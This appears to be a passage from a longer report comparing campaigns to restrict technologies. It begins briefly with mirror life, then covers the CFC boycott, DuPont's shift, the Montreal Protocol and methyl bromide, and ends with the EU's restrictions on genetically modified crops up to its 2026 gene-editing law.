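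Scientists give up little by holding back now, because nobody can yet make a mirror organism. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND that November, estimates that scientists might be able to do so in ten to thirty years. It is harder to decide which earlier steps to restrict. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and might make useful medicines, but the tools for building them could also help scientists build a whole mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in the journal *Nature* over where to draw the line, including whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, found near-universal agreement that nobody should create mirror life, but writes that preventing it is harder than one might think.

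In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct for mirror-life research and voluntary pledges from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. In late 2026 the campaign against mirror life still relied mainly on voluntary restraint. Scientists were also working on ways to detect a breach, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible method of detecting mirror organisms. The campaign has not yet faced a race like the one for insulin, in which a laboratory could gain a valuable product by going one step further than its rivals.

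## The ozone treaty and what consumers, scientists and producers each added

Companies had been selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades before anyone suspected they were harmful. CFCs cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, propelled hairspray, cleaned electronic parts and filled insulating foam with bubbles. The chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974 did not control the factories that made them, whereas the biologists of that year could stop their own experiments. Consumers, governments and eventually the manufacturers had to act, and governments took thirteen years to agree on an international limit.

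### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin scattering of it in the stratosphere, mostly 20 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. CFCs appealed to manufacturers because they do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) can then destroy ozone in two steps:

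Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Over Antarctica the damage is faster and depends on the weather. NOAA (2026), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles help chlorine destroy ozone, and each southern spring this opens the "ozone hole", a region with unusually little ozone. Nobody predicted the hole, because in the 1970s scientists expected only a slow worldwide decline in ozone.

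### The aerosol boycott

The British scientist James Lovelock invented an instrument that could detect traces of CFCs in the air, and in the early 1970s he found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to these CFCs and published their warning in *Nature* in 1974.

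Molina and Rowland held a press conference with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group of lawyers and scientists, and called for consumers to boycott CFC sprays and for governments to ban them. The two scientists estimated that losing 10 percent of the ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (quoted in Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Hairspray and deodorant made good targets because people could easily give them up or buy a roll-on or a pump spray instead.

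CFC makers fought back with full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that the two chemists were working for the KGB. DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, said that industries dependent on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. It asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, but pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

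Consumers and some of DuPont's own customers acted before federal regulators did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other companies followed and advertised that their sprays were safe for the ozone layer. Oregon and the cities of Berkeley and Ann Arbor banned CFC aerosols, and a dozen states considered bills to regulate CFCs. By the time federal agencies banned nearly all CFC aerosols in 1978, according to Andersen and colleagues, almost every American company had already given them up. The ban therefore changed little at first, but it kept companies from returning to CFCs once the public lost interest.

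The boycott succeeded with aerosols, the part of the market where CFCs were easiest to replace. Other propellants were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry later switched to them with little compulsion. But aerosols accounted for only about half of American CFC use, and nobody had an equally cheap replacement for CFCs in refrigerators. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. In terms of CFC production alone, the boycott delayed the problem by about a decade.

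### What the boycott did to DuPont's business

The boycott did more lasting damage to CFC producers' profits. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the loss of aerosol customers put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The sudden fall in demand left American producers with spare capacity. A chemical plant costs nearly as much to own when it is half idle, so they would rather sell cheaply than not sell at all. DuPont had to give its large customers big discounts, and the average inflation-adjusted price of CFCs in America stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont cut its manufacturing costs, but not by enough to restore its profits.

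European producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and France's Atochem kept their aerosol customers because their governments rejected the American approach. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. By the end of the 1970s, DuPont had a poor business at home, stronger rivals abroad and a good reason to insist that any future limit apply to Europeans too.

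DuPont had also begun to look for replacements, and spent about $70 million on them in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It found several candidates, but some were too toxic and the rest too expensive. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Customers had no reason to pay several times the price of a CFC for something that worked no better.

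### The quiet years and the lawsuit

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its rules to other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to fight the plan, but little lobbying was needed. People assumed the aerosol ban had solved the problem, and Ronald Reagan's new administration disliked regulation. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, from well over 10 percent a few years earlier. By then DuPont had stopped funding its research on substitutes.

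In March 1985, 34 countries reached a first agreement on ozone, the Vienna Convention. It committed them to share research and adopt suitable policies but set no limits on any chemical. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect the ozone layer. No environmental group attended the conference that adopted it.

A few professional campaigners had meanwhile pursued the issue in court. In 1984 NRDC sued the EPA for failing to act on its own 1980 proposal. The agency settled and agreed to decide in 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. The case involved no mass protest, but it meant that an administration opposed to regulation could no longer put off the decision.

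Two months after the Vienna meeting, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. Japanese researchers had published signs of the loss a year earlier without realising their importance. The British team's Joseph Farman held press conferences and confidently blamed CFCs, although nobody had yet proved the connection. NASA's coloured satellite images gave newspapers pictures to print, and the "hole" drew far more attention than a predicted decline of a few percent had. The discovery was a trigger event that came when the EPA already had a deadline.

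### Why DuPont changed sides

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence. They found that if CFC sales kept growing by several percent a year, as DuPont expected, the ozone layer would be significantly reduced in almost every scenario they tested. According to *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, projected harm to health was 90 percent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year than if they grew by 1.2 percent. Steed and McFarland concluded that the world should hold CFC production at its existing level.

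Steed and the head of the industry alliance also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted first. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from accumulating. In September 1986, after the alliance announced its own change of position, DuPont publicly supported an international limit.

DuPont's managers understood that a ban on CFCs could increase its revenue. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the most common CFCs. A team of experts that the EPA convened in 1987 estimated that substitutes would cost only 3 to 5 times as much to make. CFCs then sold for about $1.50 a kilogram. If a company sold 100 tonnes of CFCs at that price and a ban reduced its sales to 40 tonnes of a substitute at five times the price, its revenue would double from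 $150,000 to $300,000. The substitutes were also hard to make, so small producers would struggle to compete and profit margins would probably be higher.

Buyers could afford the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of most products. A refrigerator that used a kilogram of them would cost about $6 to $14 more. But no customer would pay even that while a competitor could still use the cheap chemical, and only governments could remove it from the market. So although the high price of substitutes had made them impossible to sell in 1980, it made regulation attractive to DuPont once the company expected regulation anyway.

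DuPont preferred a transition away from CFCs over 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted it done in about ten. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Commission signed on 16 September 1987, required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also froze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers.

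### Three explanations and the dates

Peter Haas, whose theory of expert networks became famous partly through the ozone case, argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that scientists and sympathetic officials succeeded mainly by changing the positions of the United States and DuPont, which then changed the choices facing everyone else. Some of the dates fit this argument well. DuPont changed its policy three months after its scientists began their review. In March 1988 an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over the northern hemisphere. DuPont had maintained that the science justified a limit but not immediate cuts, but within a week of the report it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

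Agreement among experts can explain why governments later tightened the Montreal Protocol better than it explains why they signed it. Experts had warned about CFCs since 1974, and for most of that time DuPont fought any rule that went beyond aerosols. Governments also signed the treaty before scientists knew what had caused the ozone hole. Researchers took the measurements that tied the hole to chlorine on flights over Antarctica at about the time of the signing, and published them afterwards.

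Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise DuPont's commercial interest. DuPont officials who helped them said that science had driven the decision, but Maxwell and Briscoe concluded that the company had largely settled on substitutes in 1986. DuPont had known since the late 1970s that substitutes would be expensive and that only regulation could create a market for them, yet it had organised a lobby against regulation. This weakens the commercial explanation, because the prospect of profit had changed little by 1986, whereas an American law had become more likely. In May 1987 the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, told a Senate hearing that bills for unilateral American controls were helping him to get a strong treaty.

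A third view credits consumers and campaigners. Their pressure seems to have brought the treaty forward by a few years without deciding whether there would be one. The boycott came too early to have forced anyone to agree to the treaty in Montreal, and environmental groups had little part in drafting it. The treaty did not meet the demand that 79 European and American groups made in 1986 for a complete phase-out within ten years. But two effects of public pressure lasted until the decision. The boycott left DuPont with a business hardly worth defending, and the lawsuit made the threat of American regulation believable. Without them, DuPont might well have resisted until 1988, when the evidence became much harder to dismiss and governments would probably have acted in any case.

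Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, science and economic incentives were all necessary. One case cannot establish that, but Europe is a partial comparison because it had the same science and similar companies without a large boycott.

### Europe's slower response

In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, decided to cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent. The United States had already banned nearly all such use. Britain and France led the resistance to further restrictions. ICI was Britain's largest industrial firm, and British consumers had not turned against spray cans as Americans had. European companies told their customers that no good alternative existed, although the aerosols they sold in the United States were already free of CFCs.

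Expected profits from expensive substitutes can't fully explain DuPont's support for regulation, because European producers could expect them too and still resisted. They suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and they agreed only to limits loose enough to let their output grow. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The boycott probably explains part of the difference, because European firms still had a profitable aerosol trade to protect. DuPont also had a longer tradition of working with regulators, and no European company faced the kind of lawsuit that had forced the EPA to act.

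Chance helped to weaken European resistance. A committee of the previous, current and next chairs of the European Community's environment ministers prepared the Community's negotiating position, and the chair changed every six months. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* notes that the committee could support stricter controls once Britain no longer had a seat on it. West Germany was by then aiming to eliminate CFCs by 2000. Britain changed its policy in 1988, when its own scientific advisers reported on the new evidence and ICI was already working on substitutes. In March 1989 the Community's twelve members agreed to phase out CFCs.

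After that, governments' positions continued to follow their companies' plans. DuPont and Atochem invested in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone. ICI concentrated on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain none. Falkner points out that most European governments then pressed for an early end to HCFCs, but France did not join them and the United States defended the chemicals. This near reversal of the roles of the early 1980s is some of the best evidence that producers influenced what governments wanted.

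Producers did not get everything they wanted, though. In 1990 the US Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and set limits on HCFCs, both at the urging of environmental groups. Many customers also did without DuPont's new products. Electronics manufacturers, for example, began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. Andersen and colleagues estimate that HFCs and similar compounds replaced ozone-depleting chemicals in only 15 percent of their former uses.

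### Methyl bromide and the limits of the bargain

Methyl bromide was harder to eliminate. Farmers used this gas to kill pests in the soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It releases bromine, which destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that rich countries would stop using it by 2005, with exceptions for treating traded goods and for "critical uses".

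American growers and the gas's manufacturers resisted the phase-out, and in 2003 the United States threatened to leave the treaty over it. For 2005, the year use of the gas was supposed to end, the country obtained critical-use exemptions equal to more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991.

The exemption rules made delay easier. A country that wanted to keep using CFCs had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. Asthma inhalers passed this test. For methyl bromide, a country could argue that farmers had no affordable alternative and that losing the gas would significantly disrupt their market. The experts who judged these claims disagreed about the alternatives, and some had links to the industry.

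No large company expected to profit from replacing methyl bromide the way DuPont had expected to profit from replacing CFCs. The costs also fell on a few well-organised growers, while the costs of replacing CFCs were spread over millions of refrigerators. Consumers had no product to boycott as they had with spray cans, because a shopper cannot tell from a strawberry how the farmer treated the soil. Scientific doubt about ozone does not explain why the two chemicals fared differently, since the same treaty and panels dealt with both.

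The treaty still gradually weakened the resistance. Exemptions shrank year by year, and American strawberry growers received their last exemption for 2016. In November 2026, governments decided that the treaty's methyl bromide committee would normally need to report only every two years.

### Why the treaty grew stricter

Andersen and colleagues, who include a former head of the treaty's secretariat, call the controls of 1987 "meagre", but the treaty succeeded largely because its members kept strengthening it. It requires them to review the controls at least every four years in light of new evidence, and in 1988 the head of the UN Environment Programme, Mostafa Tolba, set up panels of experts to advise them. Governments cannot censor the panels' findings. Tolba also welcomed engineers from industry and the armed forces, especially from organisations that had promised to give up the chemicals.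 These engineers knew whether a replacement would work, but the methyl bromide dispute shows the risk of relying on people with a stake in the answer.

The treaty offers two ways of acting on such advice. An "adjustment" speeds up the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers. Adjustments bind every member without new ratification, and a two-thirds majority can adopt them if members can't reach consensus. An "amendment" adds new chemicals or obligations and binds only the countries that ratify it. Members had adopted six sets of adjustments and five amendments by 2016.

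| Year | Agreement | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Main CFCs and halons |
| 1990 | London Amendment | Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform |
| 1992 | Copenhagen Amendment | HCFCs, methyl bromide |
| 1997 | Montreal Amendment | Trade rules for methyl bromide |
| 1999 | Beijing Amendment | Bromochloromethane, HCFC production |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | HFCs, because they warm the climate |

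The ban on trade with non-members, whose deterrent effect Barrett describes, had more force because almost every country that produced CFCs signed at the start. In developing countries, many of the factories that used the chemicals belonged to multinational companies based in member states or exported goods to those states. A government that stayed out of the treaty would have put those exports at risk.

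Trade threats alone might not have brought in the larger developing countries, whose CFC use was low but growing fast. They objected that rich countries, which consumed more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, had caused the problem. The original treaty gave countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 the members also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich countries promised to make the new technology easier to obtain but refused to force companies to license it, which protected DuPont and its rivals. On these terms, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 in rich countries and later elsewhere.

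Independent air measurements provide a check on what countries report under the treaty. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted against illegal producers. The violation went unnoticed for years, but outsiders could not have detected a comparable violation of most arms treaties at all.

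### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls, according to its Ozone Secretariat. The chemicals already in the air take decades to disappear, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared. It repeats the 2022 scientific assessment's projections that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

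Single years are a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering 10.5 million square miles at its peak. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex and estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at 2000 levels.

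The next full assessment had not appeared by early December 2026. The scientists are due to submit it on 31 December, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) already includes the executive summary.

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, or raw materials, for other products, and this exemption has become a problem. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put typical leakage at 3.6 percent and find that production has risen. They expect these emissions to delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years if nothing changes. In November 2025 the treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstocks (Earth Negotiations Bulletin,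 2025).

The treaty's members also find it harder to agree on how to fund it. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier. Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026) reports that the treaty's technical panel had estimated the need at $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion. Members could not agree on how to run new air-monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

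Even so, the treaty's limits have continued to spread to new chemicals long after the public stopped worrying about spray cans. A 2016 amendment covers HFCs, which companies developed to replace CFCs and are now replacing in turn. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all countries bound by the amendment have met their first HFC targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

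## European restrictions on genetically modified crops and whether pressure can win without expert agreement

Chemists backed the campaign against CFCs from the beginning. Some scientists also backed the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, but the European Union's official advisers had found no special danger in the crops it approved. Between 1996 and 1999, campaigners still got GM ingredients out of most supermarkets' own-brand products and helped to stop new approvals throughout the Union. Of the four cases, this is the best test of whether public pressure can bring about a restriction without expert agreement.

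### The law before the protests

Plant breeders make a GM crop by inserting a gene, often from another species, that gives the plant a new trait. The first GM crops to reach world markets in bulk were soybeans that survive a weedkiller and maize that makes Bt, a bacterial toxin that kills certain insects. American regulators decided that existing laws were enough to regulate these plants, and the European Commission, which proposes and carries out European law, at first leaned toward the same view.

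The Commission changed course partly to protect trade between member states. Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, recounts that Denmark and Germany began to regulate biotechnology themselves, which threatened to split the common market. Green parties and environmental groups meanwhile found allies in the European Parliament and in the Commission's environment department. A proposal in Parliament for a five-year ban on some products failed by one vote. In 1990 governments adopted Directive 90/220, which required an assessment of the risks to health and the environment before anyone could sell a GM organism. Because every new GM crop already needed permission, later campaigners did not have to create a system of control.

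Few shoppers took much notice of genetic modification at first. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled, low-priced purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well.

### Mad cow disease, the first shipments and the supermarkets

For years British officials had relied on scientists' advice that people could not catch "mad cow disease", or BSE, from beef. In March 1996 the government admitted that this advice had been wrong. A month later the European Commission approved a GM soybean, and early in 1997 a GM maize. Both times it overrode objections from member states and followed the advice of a committee of experts who saw no risk.

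BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it was a trigger event for the campaign. Skogstad describes how consumer and environmental groups presented it as evidence that official scientists had ignored consumers' safety. Campaigners lacked expert agreement, but they could quote some experts who publicly disagreed with the committee about GM crops.

According to Bernauer's *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003), most analysts date the start of the wider controversy to 1996–97, when the first large shipments of GM soybeans and maize arrived and Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep. American traders mixed GM soybeans with ordinary ones, which made it hard for European shoppers to avoid the GM ones. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) summarises research showing that European press coverage increased before opposition did, and that the amount of coverage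 seemed to matter more than its tone. The press may have caused some of the opposition, but editors and readers could also have been reacting to the same events.

The protests were mostly small. Activists undressed at a world food summit in Rome, occupied an office of the American seed company Monsanto in superhero costumes, blocked ships and pulled up trial crops. None of these protests came near the size of the 1982 nuclear freeze march in New York, but they gave newspapers something to photograph, and destroying trial crops made field research more expensive.

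The campaign's largest early victory came from supermarkets. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, promised to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reports that its chief executive was a member of Greenpeace. Other chains followed, more to protect their competitive position than because they thought the ingredients were unsafe. By the spring of 1999 nearly all the major European chains had made similar promises.

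These promises were fairly cheap to keep. Soya and maize were minor ingredients in most products, and companies could buy non-GM supplies or use something else, much as hairspray makers had replaced CFCs. Mohorčich explains that each company in the food chain depends on orders from the next, so when supermarkets refused GM ingredients, the effect passed to manufacturers and then towards the seed companies. Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the industry's structure was a primary reason the movement was so effective.

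The withdrawals also affected what people believed. In British focus groups, Gaskell's team heard shoppers treat the withdrawals as confirmation of their fears: "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us." A supermarket that dropped an ingredient to keep up with competitors gave customers a reason to think it was dangerous.

### How five governments stopped approvals

From 1997 Austria, Luxembourg, France and Italy banned GM crops that the European Commission had approved for the whole EU. EU law allowed a country to do this temporarily if it had evidence of a risk. The EU's top scientific committee found no new evidence to support Austria's ban, but Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the Commission was unlikely to take the countries to court soon.

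The Commission approved no new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and traceability (the ability to follow a product from farm to shop). They cited the need to restore "public and market confidence" (eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999)). Seven other governments, including Germany's, signed a milder declaration. The German environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told reporters that the result would be "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that" (Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999)).

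Five of the fifteen governments were enough to block approval because of how the EU counted votes. Larger countries had more votes, and approval needed 62 of the total of 87. France and Italy had 10 each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2. Together the five had 30 votes, which left only 57 in favour even if every other government agreed.

But a blocking minority could not stop an approval. If governments failed to reach a majority either way, the law let the Commission approve the product, as it had done with maize in 1997. The moratorium held because the Commission no longer did so. The BSE affair had damaged its authority over food, and by June 1999 it was only a caretaker, after resigning that March over mismanagement. The Independent reported that the Commission had also put applications on hold after a study suggested that GM crops might endanger a butterfly. Later field research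 found that most of the GM maize farmers were growing posed little danger to the butterfly. British officials objected that the halt would break European law, but they could not make the Commission act.

The campaigners also had elite allies in government. By 1999 Green politicians ran the environment ministries of France, Italy, Germany and Finland, and environment ministers cast the votes on GM crops. Supermarket boycotts and small protests might have achieved much less if trade ministers had made those decisions.

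### What Europeans thought

The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked about GM food in 1996 and 1999. Gaskell reports that opposition rose from 39 to 53 percent of the "decided public". This group includes only people who answered four questions (whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging) and whose answers fitted one of three common patterns, which leaves out about half of those surveyed. Among everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20 to 24 percent, while supporters fell from 32 to 21 percent. GM food therefore lost many more supporters than it gained opponents during the years when the campaign was succeeding.

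Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006), in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*, give the percentage of the decided public that supported GM food in each country:

| Country | Joined the 1999 block | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Yes | 49 | 19 | 24 | 12 |
| Luxembourg | Yes | 56 | 30 | 35 | 20 |
| France | Yes | 54 | 35 | 30 | 29 |
| Denmark | Yes | 43 | 35 | 45 | 42 |
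| Italy | Yes | 61 | 49 | 40 | 54 |
| Austria | No | 31 | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Sweden | No | 42 | 41 | 58 | 32 |
| Belgium | No | 72 | 47 | 56 | 45 |
| United Kingdom | No | 67 | 47 | 63 | 48 |
| Germany | No | 56 | 49 | 48 | 30 |
| Ireland | No | 73 | 56 | 70 | 55 |
| Portugal | No | 72 | 55 | 68 | 65 |
| Finland | No | 77 | 69 | 70 | 46 |
| Netherlands | No | 78 | 75 | 65 | 48 |
| Spain | No | 80 | 70 | 74 | 74 |

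In 1999, four of the five blocking governments came from the five countries with the least support for GM food. The other country in that group, Austria, already had its own ban. This suggests that ministers were responding to voters. But the fifth blocking government was Italy's, and Italians were slightly more favourable to GM food than the British, whose government opposed the halt, so the party in charge of the ministry mattered too.

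Between 1999 and 2002, support recovered in 11 of the 15 countries, yet the moratorium continued. Once the five governments had their veto, they did not need opposition to keep growing across Europe. The surveys cannot show whether shoppers turned against GM food before or after the supermarkets did, because nobody asked these questions between 1996 and 1999.

In the 2005 survey, most Europeans welcomed medical uses of biotechnology, including some they thought risky, so they were not rejecting technology in general. Gaskell and colleagues conclude that people will remain sceptical of GM food unless they see a benefit for themselves. The first GM crops mostly helped farmers.

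### Why companies accepted stricter rules

Bernauer calls the next stage "ratcheting up". EU law guaranteed free trade in farm goods, but each country kept some freedom to set stricter rules on health and the environment. Austria, France and others used that freedom, and their voters would not accept looser rules. Governments that favoured GM crops therefore had to choose between a divided market and stricter rules for everyone. They repeatedly accepted stricter rules because they thought a disrupted market would do them more harm.

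Food companies faced a similar choice between differing national rules and one strict rule. If national rules diverged, a manufacturer that sold the same biscuits in fifteen countries would have needed different recipes or labels, and campaigners could target it wherever its biscuits contained GM soya. One strict rule was simpler and also applied to competitors. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (Bernauer and Meins, 2003) finds that the campaigns split the industry. Supermarkets and food manufacturers, which depended on consumers, stopped supporting the seed companies. Bernauer found that farmers seeking protection from imports did little to drive the rules, although American officials often blamed European protectionism.

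A 2001 directive tightened the assessment of GM crops and required companies to monitor them after approval. The moratorium continued because, according to BioWorld, the five governments held out for rules on labelling, traceability and liability for environmental damage. Skogstad's interviews show how the two sides then compromised. Greenpeace and its allies accepted that they could not keep a ban for ever, but saw that compulsory labels could achieve much the same result. The biotechnology industry accepted that it could not dismiss consumers' worries. Laws passed in 2003 required labels on GM food and animal feed and made a new European Food Safety Authority responsible for assessing risks. Approvals resumed in 2004.

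The campaigners were right about the effect of labels. Food companies avoided GM ingredients rather than print a label that might deter customers, so few labelled products appeared. The law let shoppers choose whether to buy GM food, but supermarkets had already largely decided not to sell it.

### Why similar campaigns won less in the United States

The United States had the same crops as Europe and much of the same scientific evidence, and American activists had been criticising genetic engineering since the 1970s. Yet by 2003 more than 50 GM varieties were on the American market, with no compulsory labels. Bernauer and Meins give three reasons: Americans were less alarmed; seed companies, farmers and food manufacturers stayed united; and federal agencies made the decisions centrally. American states had much less room than EU members to set stricter rules of their own, so opponents could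 not win restrictions in one or two states and use them to push for stricter rules elsewhere.

The cost of restrictions to farmers probably mattered as well. The area planted with GM crops worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, and much of it was in the United States. By the height of the European backlash, many American farmers had money invested in GM seed. European farmers had planted very little, so few of them had an existing investment to lose.

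American campaigners did win some disputes, usually where they could put pressure on a few large buyers. Mohorčich notes that farmers stopped growing a GM potato after restaurant chains worried that activists would target their French fries. Most American GM crops became animal feed, oil or corn syrup, which are much harder for consumers to recognise. American farmers kept growing these crops, and Europe kept importing them for feed.

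### The record after 2004

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization. Bernauer, writing that year, doubted that the United States could win, but in 2006 a panel ruled largely in the complainants' favour. It held that incomplete evidence could justify only short-term restrictions, and that countries could not ban products that the EU's own experts had already assessed. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. The moratorium had ended by then, and some national bans continued despite the ruling.

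Governments still could not agree on new products, so the Commission returned to its earlier practice of approving imports on its scientists' advice without a majority of votes. Cultivation remained limited. In 2010 the Commission approved the Amflora potato, which the German company BASF had designed for industrial starch, but it left the market and an EU court annulled its approval in 2013. By 2018 the only GM crop farmers could legally grow in the EU was a Bt maize, which Spanish farmers planted on roughly 100,000 hectares.

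In 2015 an EU directive allowed countries to opt out of growing an approved GM crop for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without claiming that the crop was dangerous. Seventeen of the 28 members soon opted out, along with parts of Belgium and the United Kingdom. The directive made the restrictions more durable, because governments no longer had to find allies in Brussels or make weak scientific arguments to keep GM crops out. By adopting it, the EU also acknowledged that many of the bans had never rested on scientific evidence of danger.

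But imports for animal feed continued. European livestock farmers depend on soya from North and South America, most of it genetically modified, and replacing it would be expensive. The feed must be labelled, but meat, milk and eggs from animals that eat it need no label, so shoppers cannot easily boycott it, just as they cannot tell whether a farmer used methyl bromide on strawberries. As the cost view would predict, Europe kept out the GM crops it could easily do without and continued to buy the ones it needed.

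### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

Europe wrote its GM rules when genetic engineers mainly moved genes between species. Newer methods, which EU law calls new genomic techniques, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place or add genes only from plants that breeders could cross with it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with the newer methods of altering DNA fell under the GM rules. The Commission concluded in 2021 that those rules did not suit such plants, partly because laboratories sometimes cannot distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one.

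On 17 June 2026, after almost three years of negotiation, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. To qualify, a plant must stay within limits on the size and number of its genetic changes, and plants with more copies of their genome may have more changes. Category 1 plants are exempt from the GM rules, including the food labelling rules. Edited plants that do not qualify fall into category 2 and remain under the GM rules with some adjustments. Countries can still ban farmers from growing category 2 plants, according to Food Safety Magazine.

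The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028, according to GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted* (2026). In late 2026, companies wanting to sell edited plants in the EU therefore still had to follow the old procedure.

The reform leaves the older restriction largely intact. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the existing law, and according to the new text, there is no sign that the rules for them need to change. Edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. These were the main traits of the soybeans and maize that arrived in 1996. The reform also does not cover farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*).

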